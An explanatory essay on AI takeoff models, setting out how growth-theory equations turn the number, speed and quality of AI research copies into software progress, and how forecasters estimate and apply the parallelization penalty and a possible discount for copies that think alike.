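# How AI takeoff models discount research by many similar AI copies

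## How do takeoff models turn a number of AI copies into research progress?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from helping with AI research to doing all of it, and then become far more capable than people. A takeoff model is a set of equations that forecasts how fast that would happen. Economists and AI forecasters mostly build these models from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies how research effort turns into better technology. In these models, human researchers are the main source of ideas until AI systems can do their work, after which AI helps improve itself. Many of the models keep the number of computer chips fixed and improve only the software. If progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

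The forecasts begin with a jump in the number of researchers. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, but a company can copy a trained AI model and run as many copies at once as its hardware allows. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the machines that trained it can then run a great many. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that probably hundreds of thousands of copies of the leading systems of early 2025 could run at once, each producing about ten words a second, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

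Other estimates start from the number of tokens a company's AI models can produce. Tokens are the pieces of text, each about the size of a short word, that these models read and write. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, starts with a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day on OpenAI's hardware. A person thinking for eight hours gets through roughly 240,000 tokens, so dividing by that figure gives about 80 million workers. Dividing instead by the tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 model needed for software tasks that take humans a known amount of time gives 2.4 million to 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, all the leading AI companies together had roughly 10,000 employees. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) did a similar division in *What if automating AI R&D triggers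 an intelligence explosion?* and got between 2 million and 200 million researchers for a single company.

These figures hold only for work that AI can do, and only if running it takes about as much computation as it does today. Forethought's paper describes a weaker start, in which the first fully automated researchers need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people, at least until the software needed less computation to run.

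Another difficulty with counting tokens is that the count would be the same if every copy wrote the same page. To make a forecast from a number of copies, a modeler has to decide how much the copies contribute as researchers, and most do this with one short equation.

### The law of motion

A law of motion is an equation for how fast something changes, given its present state. The usual one for AI software descends from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. In the version that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses, leaving out some constants that only set units, it reads:

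dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

- S is the quality of AI software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it improves. Forethought measures S in copies: any improvement worth as much as doubling the number of copies on the same chips counts as one doubling of S.
- R is research input. It combines L, cognitive labor (the thinking that goes into research, whoever does it), with C, the computing power available for experiments.
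- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. At α = 0.5, doubling L while C stays put raises R by a factor of 1.41.
- λ is the parallelization penalty. At λ = 1, twice the research input gives twice the pace. At λ = 0.6 it gives 1.52 times the pace.
- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.25, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate that a given research input can sustain by about 16%.
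- a is a constant that fits the equation to the pace of progress at the start.

Takeoff models include λ because researchers can duplicate each other's work. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can at least make twice as much of the same product and sell it all. But when two research teams produce the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes", and their evidence for its size comes from human research.

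Full automation adds a third equation, L = k · S, where k is another constant. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which doubles the labor supply. The added labor then improves the software further, creating a feedback loop.

### When progress accelerates

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how S enters the growth rate. Dividing the law of motion by S gives the proportional growth rate of software:

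g = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

Now put k · S in place of L inside R. Computing power does not change, so a, k and C all collapse into one constant, and what remains is:

g = constant · S^(λα − β)

The returns to research are r = λα/β. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as the software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows, and if r is exactly 1, the software grows at a steady exponential rate.

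r also has a meaning that someone could check against history. Suppose labor has been growing at a steady rate, with experimental compute constant, and software has been growing steadily too. For g to stay constant, the growth of L times λα must cancel the growth of S times β. So software's growth rate divided by labor's growth rate equals λα/β. In other words, r is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative cognitive labor spent on research doubles. (Under steady growth the running total of labor doubles as often as labor itself.)

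A toy model in Forethought's earlier paper illustrates the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on. Progress then explodes, because the whole infinite series adds up to 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. (In the notation above, with λ and α both set to 1, r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.) The toy model also counts every paper as new, however many researchers are writing.

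Forethought's median choices in the later paper are less generous. They are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which make r only 1.2, so each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before. With the same α and β, r falls below 1 if λ drops below 0.5.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition by a more general method. They add up the strength of every path by which better algorithms lead to further improvements, and acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. Here there are two paths, a direct one of strength 1 − β and one through AI labor of strength λα, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λα exceeds β. Their rough calibration puts current feedback below the threshold. To reach it, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, would have to raise AI research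 productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think the figure has been rising.

Taken literally, the equation implies that software quality becomes infinite in finite time if r stays above 1. Forethought avoids this by letting r fall towards zero as software nears its physical limits. Ord (2026) raises a different objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He argues that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop also shrinks rapidly towards zero, and that standard models leave that time out.

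### More copies, faster copies, better copies

A company with better software can use it to run more copies, run each copy faster, or make each copy a better researcher. The equation combines all three in L, even though they are not equally useful.

In an example from Forethought, 30 equally able AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system thinks 30 times as fast, so total labor rises 900-fold. The 30-fold rise in number multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^(λα), or 2.8, and the 30-fold rise in speed multiplies it by 30^α, or 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast.

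Increasing speed accelerates research more than increasing headcount does, because λ does not apply to speed. One researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can finish the first idea, see that it failed and choose the second accordingly, whereas 30 researchers starting at the same moment cannot learn from each other's failures. α still applies, since even a very fast thinker needs experiments. Strictly speaking, though, the law of motion above applies λ to all of R, including speed, so 900 times the labor yields a speed-up of only 7.7. About half of the 15-fold figure therefore comes from treating serial speed separately from headcount.

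The quality of AI copies is harder to account for than their number. Forethought converts quality into copies, counting software as having doubled when a more capable model speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. Its central estimate is that doubling training efficiency and using the gain to train a more capable model speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of copies twice. This estimate is based on toy machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and Forethought calls the underlying assumptions speculative. The estimate also depends on how much extra copies add, because the less they add, the more of them it takes to match a given gain in quality.

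Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects treating a larger number of researchers as a substitute for talent. Tadepalli finds it implausible that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of AI labor that a given stock of chips supplies on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and it occurs in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them. Because efficiency gains add copies, the value of each added copy still matters a great deal in this model.

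### A hundred ideas

None of this depends on whether the researchers resemble one another, but a small example shows why that could matter. Suppose a field has 1,000 promising ideas, and 100 people with different training and habits each propose one at random. On average, they propose about 95 distinct ideas. Now suppose 100 copies of one AI model do the same. The copies are just as able and their ideas are just as good, but because they share the same training, they all pick at random from the same 50 ideas. On average, they propose about 43 distinct ideas.

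Of the 57 proposals that the copies waste, the varied group would also have wasted about 5 through ordinary duplicated effort, which λ is meant to cover. The other 52 are wasted because the copies think alike.

| Researchers | Distinct ideas, varied group | Distinct ideas, near-identical copies | Further loss from sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 8% |
| 100 | 95 | 43 | 54% |
| 200 | 181 | 49 | 73% |

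The last column shows the diversity discount, which is the effective research labor lost because AI copies think alike, beyond what equally able but varied researchers would lose. Effective research labor is a model's measure of a workforce's research input after adjusting for number, speed, quality and overlap. "Diversity discount" is a descriptive name, not a standard parameter, and the law of motion has no symbol for it. In this example, the discount is a percentage that grows with the number of copies.

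Trammell comes closest to stating the idea. Even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, the copies would share their biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. Trammell calls this a severe limitation of present systems, but says investment in making the copies more varied should eventually remove it.

Others doubt that the loss is large. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, a critic attacked its default assumption that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to computing power and software quality combined. The critic argued that each AI is an identical clone and brings no new background. The reply was a thought experiment about duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. In it, her copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company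 that hired ordinary engineers would have to settle for weaker and weaker ones. The critic granted that a few Avas would be fine but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to entrench her blind spots. The table suggests how both sides could be right, since ten copies lose very little of their value and two hundred lose most of it. But the table assumes a fixed pool of 50 ideas, and the two sides disagree about whether retraining would widen that pool.

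The numbers in the example are invented, but the overlap is real, and it was extreme among older systems. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts a study by Si and colleagues in which a language model generated 4,000 research ideas per topic and only about 200 were unique. Knowledge at Wharton reports a brainstorming study by Meincke and colleagues in which 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the human group's. Meincke attributes this to repeated sessions with the same prompt drawing on the same underlying distribution.

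A larger and newer comparison, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), found a much smaller gap. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas with five language models and measured how much the ideas differed in meaning. On average, the ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers from the same research areas. The gap was about 11% for GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model. These percentages compare average distances, so they can't be converted into a count of distinct ideas. The runs also started from many different sets of five papers, which gave the AI some variety to begin with.

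Prompting also affects how similar the models' answers are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) sorted answers from fifteen models by their core idea. The most common idea on a topic accounted for 48% of classifiable answers. Rewording the prompt, for instance by asking the model to write as a poet, reduced that to about 34%.

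## What does the parallelization penalty measure, and how is it estimated?

Takeoff models borrow λ from growth economics, where it first described national economies with a growing number of human scientists. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that the size of λ matters for AI because automating research may be enough to speed up growth if the research can run in parallel on a large scale, but growth could stay bounded if it can't.

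### Where λ comes from

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, a constant number of researchers is enough to keep technology improving at a constant percentage rate, and a larger number raises that rate for good. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this did not fit the record. The number of scientists and engineers doing research had risen several-fold since 1950, and growth had not risen with it. Leaving out a constant, Jones's replacement was:

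dA/dt = A^φ · L^λ

Here A is the stock of ideas and L is the number of researchers. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and takeoff models express this effect as β = 1 − φ. Jones let λ fall below 1 to allow for duplicated discoveries, which explains why the exponent is included but doesn't measure how much duplication there is.

Jones and John Williams later used the phrase "stepping on toes" for this effect. In a 2000 paper on whether private companies do too little research, they treated duplication as one of four ways companies' incentives go wrong. A company that joins a race for a discovery has no reason to care that it lowers its rivals' chances. After calibrating their model, Jones and Williams found that the economy usually does too little research, with exceptions only when duplication is strong and interest rates are high. They used the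 strength of duplication as an input to this exercise.

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns to research, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), leaves out λ, which amounts to setting it at 1. The paper starts by treating economic growth as research productivity times the number of researchers. Every added researcher therefore counts in full, and any shortfall in growth shows up as falling research productivity.

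By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the effective number of US researchers has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) report in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that these aggregate figures imply a φ of −2.1, which makes β 3.1. With λ at 1, doubling research therefore produces about a third of a doubling in productivity. If Bloom and colleagues had set λ at 0.6, the same data would have given a β of about 1.9, and doubling research would still produce the same gain in productivity.

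### What a λ fitted to human data can contain

Suppose an economist fits λ to the history of some field anyway. The exponent will pick up anything that makes a doubled workforce less than twice as productive, including:

- Duplicated effort, the cause Jones had in mind.
- Talent dilution. A field that expands quickly has to hire people who would not have made the cut before.
- Coordination costs. Members of a large group spend more of their time dividing up work, reviewing it and keeping each other informed.
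- Steps that must happen in sequence. If the result of one experiment determines the design of the next, extra people cannot start the second one early.
- Scarce equipment. Twice as many scientists with the same number of instruments will spend some of their time waiting.

The distortion from leaving out research equipment can be large. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates an elasticity of substitution between research equipment and research labor of 0.7 to 0.8, using US patent applications from 1968 to 2019. An elasticity below 1 means that neither input can easily replace the other, so when an equation contains only people, a shortage of equipment looks like a low return to adding people. Takeoff models that include computing power avoid part of this problem. But their usual formula, L^α · C^(1−α), fixes the elasticity at exactly 1, which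 assumes easier substitution, and so a higher return to extra labor, than the patent estimate implies.

Only talent dilution has a careful estimate of its own. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that the number of US researchers grew more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and that their share of the labor force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. To estimate how researchers' average ability changed, they fitted to pay data a model in which people choose whether to attend college and whether to go into research.

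Two patterns in the data led Ekerdt and Wu to conclude that researchers' average ability fell by about 49%. Pay became more unequal among researchers as the field grew, as one would expect if it was taking in people from further down the range of ability. People who left research also earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are less able than average. Almost all of the fall in ability came from the expansion of college education. Selection among graduates slightly raised average ability, because a shrinking share of them went into research.

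This effect is large enough to account for a typical λ by itself. Six times as many researchers at 51% of the original ability supply about 3.1 times the labor. An economist who knew β but assumed constant ability would estimate a λ of about 0.62 from that history, even if no two researchers in the example had ever had the same idea.

Talent dilution is not strictly a parallelization penalty because, as Ekerdt and Wu point out, it depends on the share of the population that does research, whereas λ applies to the number of researchers. If a country's population doubled and the share stayed the same, average ability would not change, but twice as many researchers could duplicate each other's work. Average ability therefore stops falling from dilution when the share stops rising, while a λ below 1 keeps its effect for as long as the number of researchers grows.

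Assuming that average researcher ability stayed constant, Ekerdt and Wu get a φ of −0.8 from their own count of researchers, or a β of 1.8. Correcting for the fall in average ability raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, which corresponds to a β of roughly 1. The wage adjustment that Bloom and colleagues use does not correct for this fall. They divide research spending by the average pay of college-educated men, but average pay also falls when average ability does. If both halve, dividing by pay gives the number of researchers, with no adjustment for their lower ability.

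The estimate's weak point is that it infers ability from pay. Researchers' pay might have become more unequal for another reason, such as older researchers being rewarded for past inventions. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu found that pay also spread out similarly among researchers aged 35 or younger, which counts against that explanation. In the same appendix, they extend the data to 2021 and estimate that ability fell by 52.6%.

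Patent data show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Inventors whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the gap could partly reflect experience, since newcomers may need longer to learn the existing knowledge in their field.

### Why smooth growth reveals only a ratio

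Even with a perfect count of researchers, all equally able, λ would be hard to measure. The difficulty lies in the equation for software's growth rate, g = a · R^λ · S^(−β). If research input R has grown at a steady rate n while g stayed constant, the effects of R and S must cancel, as in the earlier calculation of r:

λ · n = β · g, and therefore λ/β = g/n

The data contain two growth rates, but the equation has two unknown exponents plus the constant a. The growth rates fix only the ratio of the exponents. For any exponents with that ratio, a can be chosen to match the level of g, so the data can't determine λ.

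For example, if research input doubles every 12 months and software quality doubles every 8 months, software doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of input, so λ/β is 1.5. All the pairs in this table reproduce that history exactly, but they imply different effects from a sudden doubling of research input.

| λ | β | λ/β | Pace after an overnight doubling of research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.23 times as fast |
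| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.52 times as fast |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.83 times as fast |

The extra researchers add little in the first row, where ideas slowly get harder to find, and a great deal in the last row, where ideas quickly get harder to find. Under steady growth the two effects offset each other in every row, so the history looks the same in all of them.

A sudden change in input, such as a doubling, would make it possible to estimate λ and β separately. On the day after the doubling, software quality is still what it was, so the size of the jump in pace depends only on λ. The boost then fades as the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas, and β can be estimated from how fast it fades. Most of the boost is gone within a year with the values in the last row, while losing half of it takes about three years with those in the first row.

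Economists rarely observe a jump like that, because national research workforces mostly grow a few percent a year. Estimates of β depend heavily on where the variation comes from. Bloom and colleagues' smooth aggregate data imply a β of 3.1, and Jones considered values as high as 20 in a 2002 paper. Ekerdt and Wu contrast these values with a study by Peters, who used the mass expulsions into Germany after the Second World War as a sudden shock to population. That study's φ of 0.88 implies a β of only 0.12.

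Comparing countries also avoids relying on a single smooth trend. In *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (2000), Michael Porter and Scott Stern used differences in patenting among rich countries over time. They found that a country's research productivity rises in proportion to its stock of past ideas, which corresponds to a β of zero. The three estimates of β use different outputs (patents, national productivity and regional growth), so there is no reason to expect them to match. Still, converting a well-measured ratio into a λ requires knowing β, and these estimates range from 0 to 20.

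### Estimates from AI research

AI software has a shorter history and less data than national economies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is the main recent attempt to estimate the returns to AI software research. Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error) and language models. To measure software quality, they used estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen.

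For research input, they used publication records from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. They describe the measure as the number of papers in each field, while Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of unique authors. The choice would matter for λ, because a paper written by ten people adds ten to a count of authors but only one to a count of papers. Counting papers also removes some talent dilution before the fitting starts, because a researcher who publishes less adds less to the total.

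The data on software quality were even more limited. Each field had one average growth rate instead of yearly measurements, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress had been constant. They used Bayesian inference, one of several methods described in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). This method starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Ho and Whitfill chose fairly wide starting ranges, under which exponential growth was the typical outcome. But one growth rate is not enough to determine both exponents, λ and β, so their separate estimates must depend heavily on those starting ranges.

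The central estimates of λ/β are between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill call this ratio the returns to research, but their research input combines labor with computing power for experiments. A software intelligence explosion increases only the labor, so r is λ/β multiplied by α, labor's weight in research. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share of research spending at about two thirds, leaving one third for labor. That divides all their estimates by three. The central ones fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and progress would slow down. This result depends on how much research slows when computing power stops growing, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on that mixed.

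A second calculation avoids counting papers. It uses growth rates at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, stated as continuous annual rates:

- computing power: 1.3
- staff: 0.85
- software efficiency, from estimates for language models generally: 1.1

Weighting computing power at 0.67 and staff at 0.33 gives a combined research input that grows at about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 makes λ/β about 0.96, and the part due to labor alone is about 0.32. Counting only staff would have given 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, from the same data. That estimate would have wrongly credited staff with the gains from added computing power, making a fizzle look like an explosion.

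Chan and colleagues warn that this bias also affects the estimates based on publications. Research labor and computing power grew together over the period, and some software improvements help mainly at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones.

Other errors have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools, so they understate progress. A count of language-model papers also omits ideas borrowed from other fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think the true input, including academic research, has probably grown more slowly than the input at AI companies, which would make the company-based estimate of returns too low.

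### A penalty that comes out as a bonus

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Taken literally, this λ means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and having ten times as many makes it 25 times as fast. There would be no parallelization penalty, because each new researcher would make the existing ones more productive.

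That can happen on a small scale. Two people with different skills may finish a project that neither could finish alone, and one person's software tool may save time for a whole field. But it is implausible for an entire research field that is already large, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 in earlier estimates unrealistic. They attribute these estimates to a shortage of data and hope the ratio can still be estimated reasonably well.

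The figure of 1.40 is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers rarely duplicate each other's work, just as a fitted λ of 0.6 would be poor evidence that they often do. Neither number comes from comparing what different researchers produced, and a fit like this can't be used to distinguish whether people missed an idea because there were too few of them or because they all thought alike.

The average also shows why a modeler cannot safely take λ from one source and β from another. Suppose someone finds a λ of 1.40 absurd and replaces it with 0.6, but leaves β at 1.01. The ratio of λ to β drops from 1.39 to 0.59, and the forecast changes from an explosion to a fizzle without any new evidence about AI progress. To stay consistent with the history behind the original estimates, β would also have to fall to about 0.43. This would return the ratio to 1.39, but progress would accelerate more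 slowly with each doubling of software, because that acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

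## What does each takeoff model assume about an extra parallel researcher?

Forecasters have had to choose values for λ despite this weak evidence, and their choices mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.7. If λ applies only to headcount, making a company's research staff 100 times as large speeds up progress as much as making the original staff work 100^λ times as fast. That is 25 times as fast at a λ of 0.7, 16 times at 0.6, 10 times at 0.5 and about 6 times at 0.4. Without a penalty, it would be 100 times.

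The values aren't directly comparable, though, because modelers apply the exponent to different inputs. In some models it discounts all research inputs, including computing power. In others it discounts only headcount or only programming. Several recent models don't need a value for λ.

### A single exponent on research input

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was one of the first formal models of AI takeoff. The AI Futures Project's later forecast, *AI Futures Model* (2025), briefly describes how Davidson's model works. Davidson divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and forecast how much more computing power it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do all of them. The share of tasks AI can do and the computing power for AI workers and for experiments determine the research input. A growth equation of the same family as Jones's turns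 that input into better software.

Davidson's default penalty is 0.7, so doubling the research input makes progress 1.62 times as fast. The model represents AI workers as computing power that performs tasks, so it has no variable for whether they think alike. With Davidson's settings, it forecast artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) for 2040. Computing power and software have improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for this moves the median forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

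Forethought's two papers from 2025 cover a narrower question, starting from the point at which AI can do all AI research and leaving out hardware research. In the first, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask only whether progress would then speed up or slow down. That depends on r, the returns to research, which they could estimate without finding λ separately. They compared how fast software had doubled in various fields with how fast research input had grown, and Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4. Unless the modeler adjusts r afterwards, this method assumes that an extra AI copy contributes as much as an extra human researcher did in the historical data.

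Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote the second paper, which also forecasts how fast progress would accelerate. For that they need a value for λ. From the law of motion, they derive how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time · 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p = λα

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. The size of p determines how quickly they shorten. Forethought defines p as the number of times the pace of progress would double if the amount of parallel thinking suddenly doubled. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, p is 0.3. Doubling the number of copies therefore makes progress 1.23 times as fast, and multiplying the number by 100 makes progress 4 times as fast.

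Davidson and Houlden explain why λ should be below 1 with the old joke that nine women can't make a baby in a month. This is a good reason to expect some penalty, but steps that must happen in sequence slow a perfectly varied team as much as a team of clones.

The simulations draw p from a range of 0.15 to 0.6, so 100 times as many copies make progress 2 to 16 times as fast. If α stayed at 0.5, λ would be 0.3 at the lower end of this range and an implausible 1.2 at the upper end. The upper end makes more sense as uncertainty about α, because a λ of 0.75 and an α of 0.8 would also give a p of 0.6.

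Davidson and Houlden draw p and r independently, even though both contain λα. They defend this by pointing out that the best evidence is about r, so anyone who raises λα should raise β to match. But if someone lowers p in Forethought's online calculator to represent near-identical copies and leaves r unchanged, the implied β falls too. With r at 1.2, cutting p from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts β from 0.25 to 0.125. This makes the extra copies less useful, but it also has the odd effect of making ideas easier to find, which compensates for the loss.

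Lowering p also leaves the initial jump in speed unchanged, because the simulations draw that jump separately, from a range of 2 to 32 times with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden chose the range after comparing several estimates. The 15-fold speed-up from 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast is the only one of these estimates that uses λ explicitly. Another came from a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much this workforce would speed up AI progress, they gave answers equivalent to about a 10-fold speed-up in software, but their separate estimates of the gains from different sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, combined to 28-fold. The respondents had to judge for themselves how much the AI workers would get in each other's way, so the range also reflects their unstated assumptions about the parallelization penalty.

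Forethought applies λ either to the whole research input or only to headcount, and the choice also changes how much extra computing power speeds up progress. Doubling both the researchers and the computing power for experiments makes progress 1.52 times as fast if λ applies to the whole input and 1.74 times as fast if it applies only to headcount. This difference doesn't affect Forethought's main simulations, which keep computing power constant, but it would matter in a forecast where a company keeps buying chips.

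In Forethought's model, AI researchers are as capable as the people they replace, and the equations don't account for how similar the AIs are to each other. When Davidson and Houlden discuss the AIs being copies, they treat it as an advantage. People have to coordinate through language, which is slow and imperfect, but copies of one model might be able to share their internal states directly. Davidson and Houlden guess that better coordination could contribute a factor of 3 to 10, and they include this in their estimate of how far AI software could improve before it reaches its limits.

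### Headcount and speed

Forethought also checks the initial jump by imagining a leading AI company with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Anyone who thinks this would make progress much slower has some reason to expect the opposite change to make it much faster.

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland explored this idea in 2025 by comparing three imaginary companies, one slow, one normal and one automated. The automated company has 50 times as many workers as the normal one, and they are more capable and 50 times as fast. The comparison tests intuitions about these companies, so it doesn't depend on a particular equation or a fitted λ.

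In the online discussion that followed, someone objected that parallelization penalties might be severe in practice. The person who replied used an exponent (λ) of 0.4, which they described as about the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed came from studies of software. At 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is worth as much as making the original workers about 5 times as fast. The equivalent speedup is 10 times at a λ of 0.6 and 15 times at 0.7. The automated company's workers are also 50 times as fast, which is a much larger gain than any of these, so the company would keep its advantage even if most of its workers were redundant.

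The 0.4 was therefore a deliberately pessimistic assumption made for the sake of argument, not a default value like Davidson's 0.7. It also doesn't describe how the workers differ from each other. Another participant suggested replacing such guesses with small models of how research results depend on one another. Extra workers have little to do if each result depends on the last, but a company can use them to try many independent routes to the same goal where those exist.

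### Coding, experiments and research taste

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose model, released in December 2025, treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Coding is the work of building and running experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. The number of workers matters only for coding. Their labor becomes research progress in five steps:

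1. On each coding task, human and AI labor add up. AI labor is the computing power that the company assigns to the task, multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it.
2. The tasks combine into total coding labor, L. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third, so a surplus of labor on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another.
3. Raising L to the power λ, which is about 0.5, converts it into serial coding labor. This is the amount of parallel labor restated as an increase in speed.
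4. Serial coding labor combines with C, the computing power for experiments, to give experiment throughput, X.
5. Throughput multiplied by research taste, T, gives research effort, which improves the software.

The last two steps are:

X = [a · (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) · (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

dS/dt = T · X · S^(1−β)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of experiments and coding. As an example of the third step, the model's median estimate is that AI tools at the start of 2026 helped coding as much as having 1.8 times as many coders. The model takes the square root of 1.8, so it treats this as coders working 1.34 times as fast.

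Computing power has its own exponent of 0.65, so doubling it multiplies the amount of experimentation by 1.57. This penalizes running more experiments at once, and Forethought's model has no separate equivalent. Doubling both the coders and the computing power multiplies throughput by between 1.41 and 1.57, depending on the value of *a*.

The value of ρ implies an elasticity of substitution between coding and experiments of about 0.87, slightly above the 0.7 to 0.8 that Growiec and colleagues estimated from patents and below the value of exactly 1 in Forethought's model. Because the elasticity is below 1, no amount of coding can make up for a lack of experiments. If a were 0.5, 100 times as much coding labor would raise throughput 2.9-fold, 10,000 times as much would raise it 6.7-fold, and an infinite amount would raise it about 87-fold. The limit is highly uncertain. The developers' 90%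 interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times. At the low end, λ hardly matters because a company soon has all the coding labor it can use.

The model treats research taste differently. It assumes that a human researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces the people whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's overall taste is the average of everyone who remains. Once AI has better taste than all of them, the company's taste equals the AI's.

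Because the model averages taste, a company's average is 3.7 whether it has one AI with a taste of 3.7, 100,000 copies of that AI, or 100,000 very different researchers who each have a taste of 3.7. Different researchers would probably notice different opportunities, but the formula doesn't count this benefit, so it can't count the harm of a shared blind spot either. One of the developers acknowledged in an online discussion that the model also doesn't really cover how human and AI taste might complement each other.

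In the fastest takeoffs, the number of workers can drop out of the calculation entirely. Suppose taste doubles m times whenever software quality doubles, and hold throughput constant. Dividing the last equation by S gives the growth rate of software:

g = constant · S^(m − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if m is greater than β, whatever the value of λ. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity and says it is usually what makes the fastest takeoffs possible. In such a takeoff, near-identical copies would slow progress mainly by choosing worse experiments as a group. The developers would have to lower T to include that loss, since changing λ would have very little effect.

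The developers describe some of the model's values as intuitive guesses. The model applies the same λ to human and AI coding labor. A commenter suggested that AI workers might coordinate better than people and so have a smaller penalty, and one of the developers agreed that the two should ideally have different penalties. They were discussing a possible advantage of AI workers, but separate penalties could also represent a disadvantage from thinking alike.

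The model's forecasts have changed since then. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The listed reasons include newer data on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and a shorter estimate of how long that length takes to double. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thinks AI must handle before it can automate coding. None of these changes concerns λ or the similarity of AI workers.

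### Models that leave λ open

Tadepalli's October 2026 model uses the same law of motion as Forethought's, with an exponent λ between 0 and 1 on total research output. Tadepalli estimates combinations of λ and other parameters from growth rates, as Eth and Davidson did, and never assigns λ itself a number.

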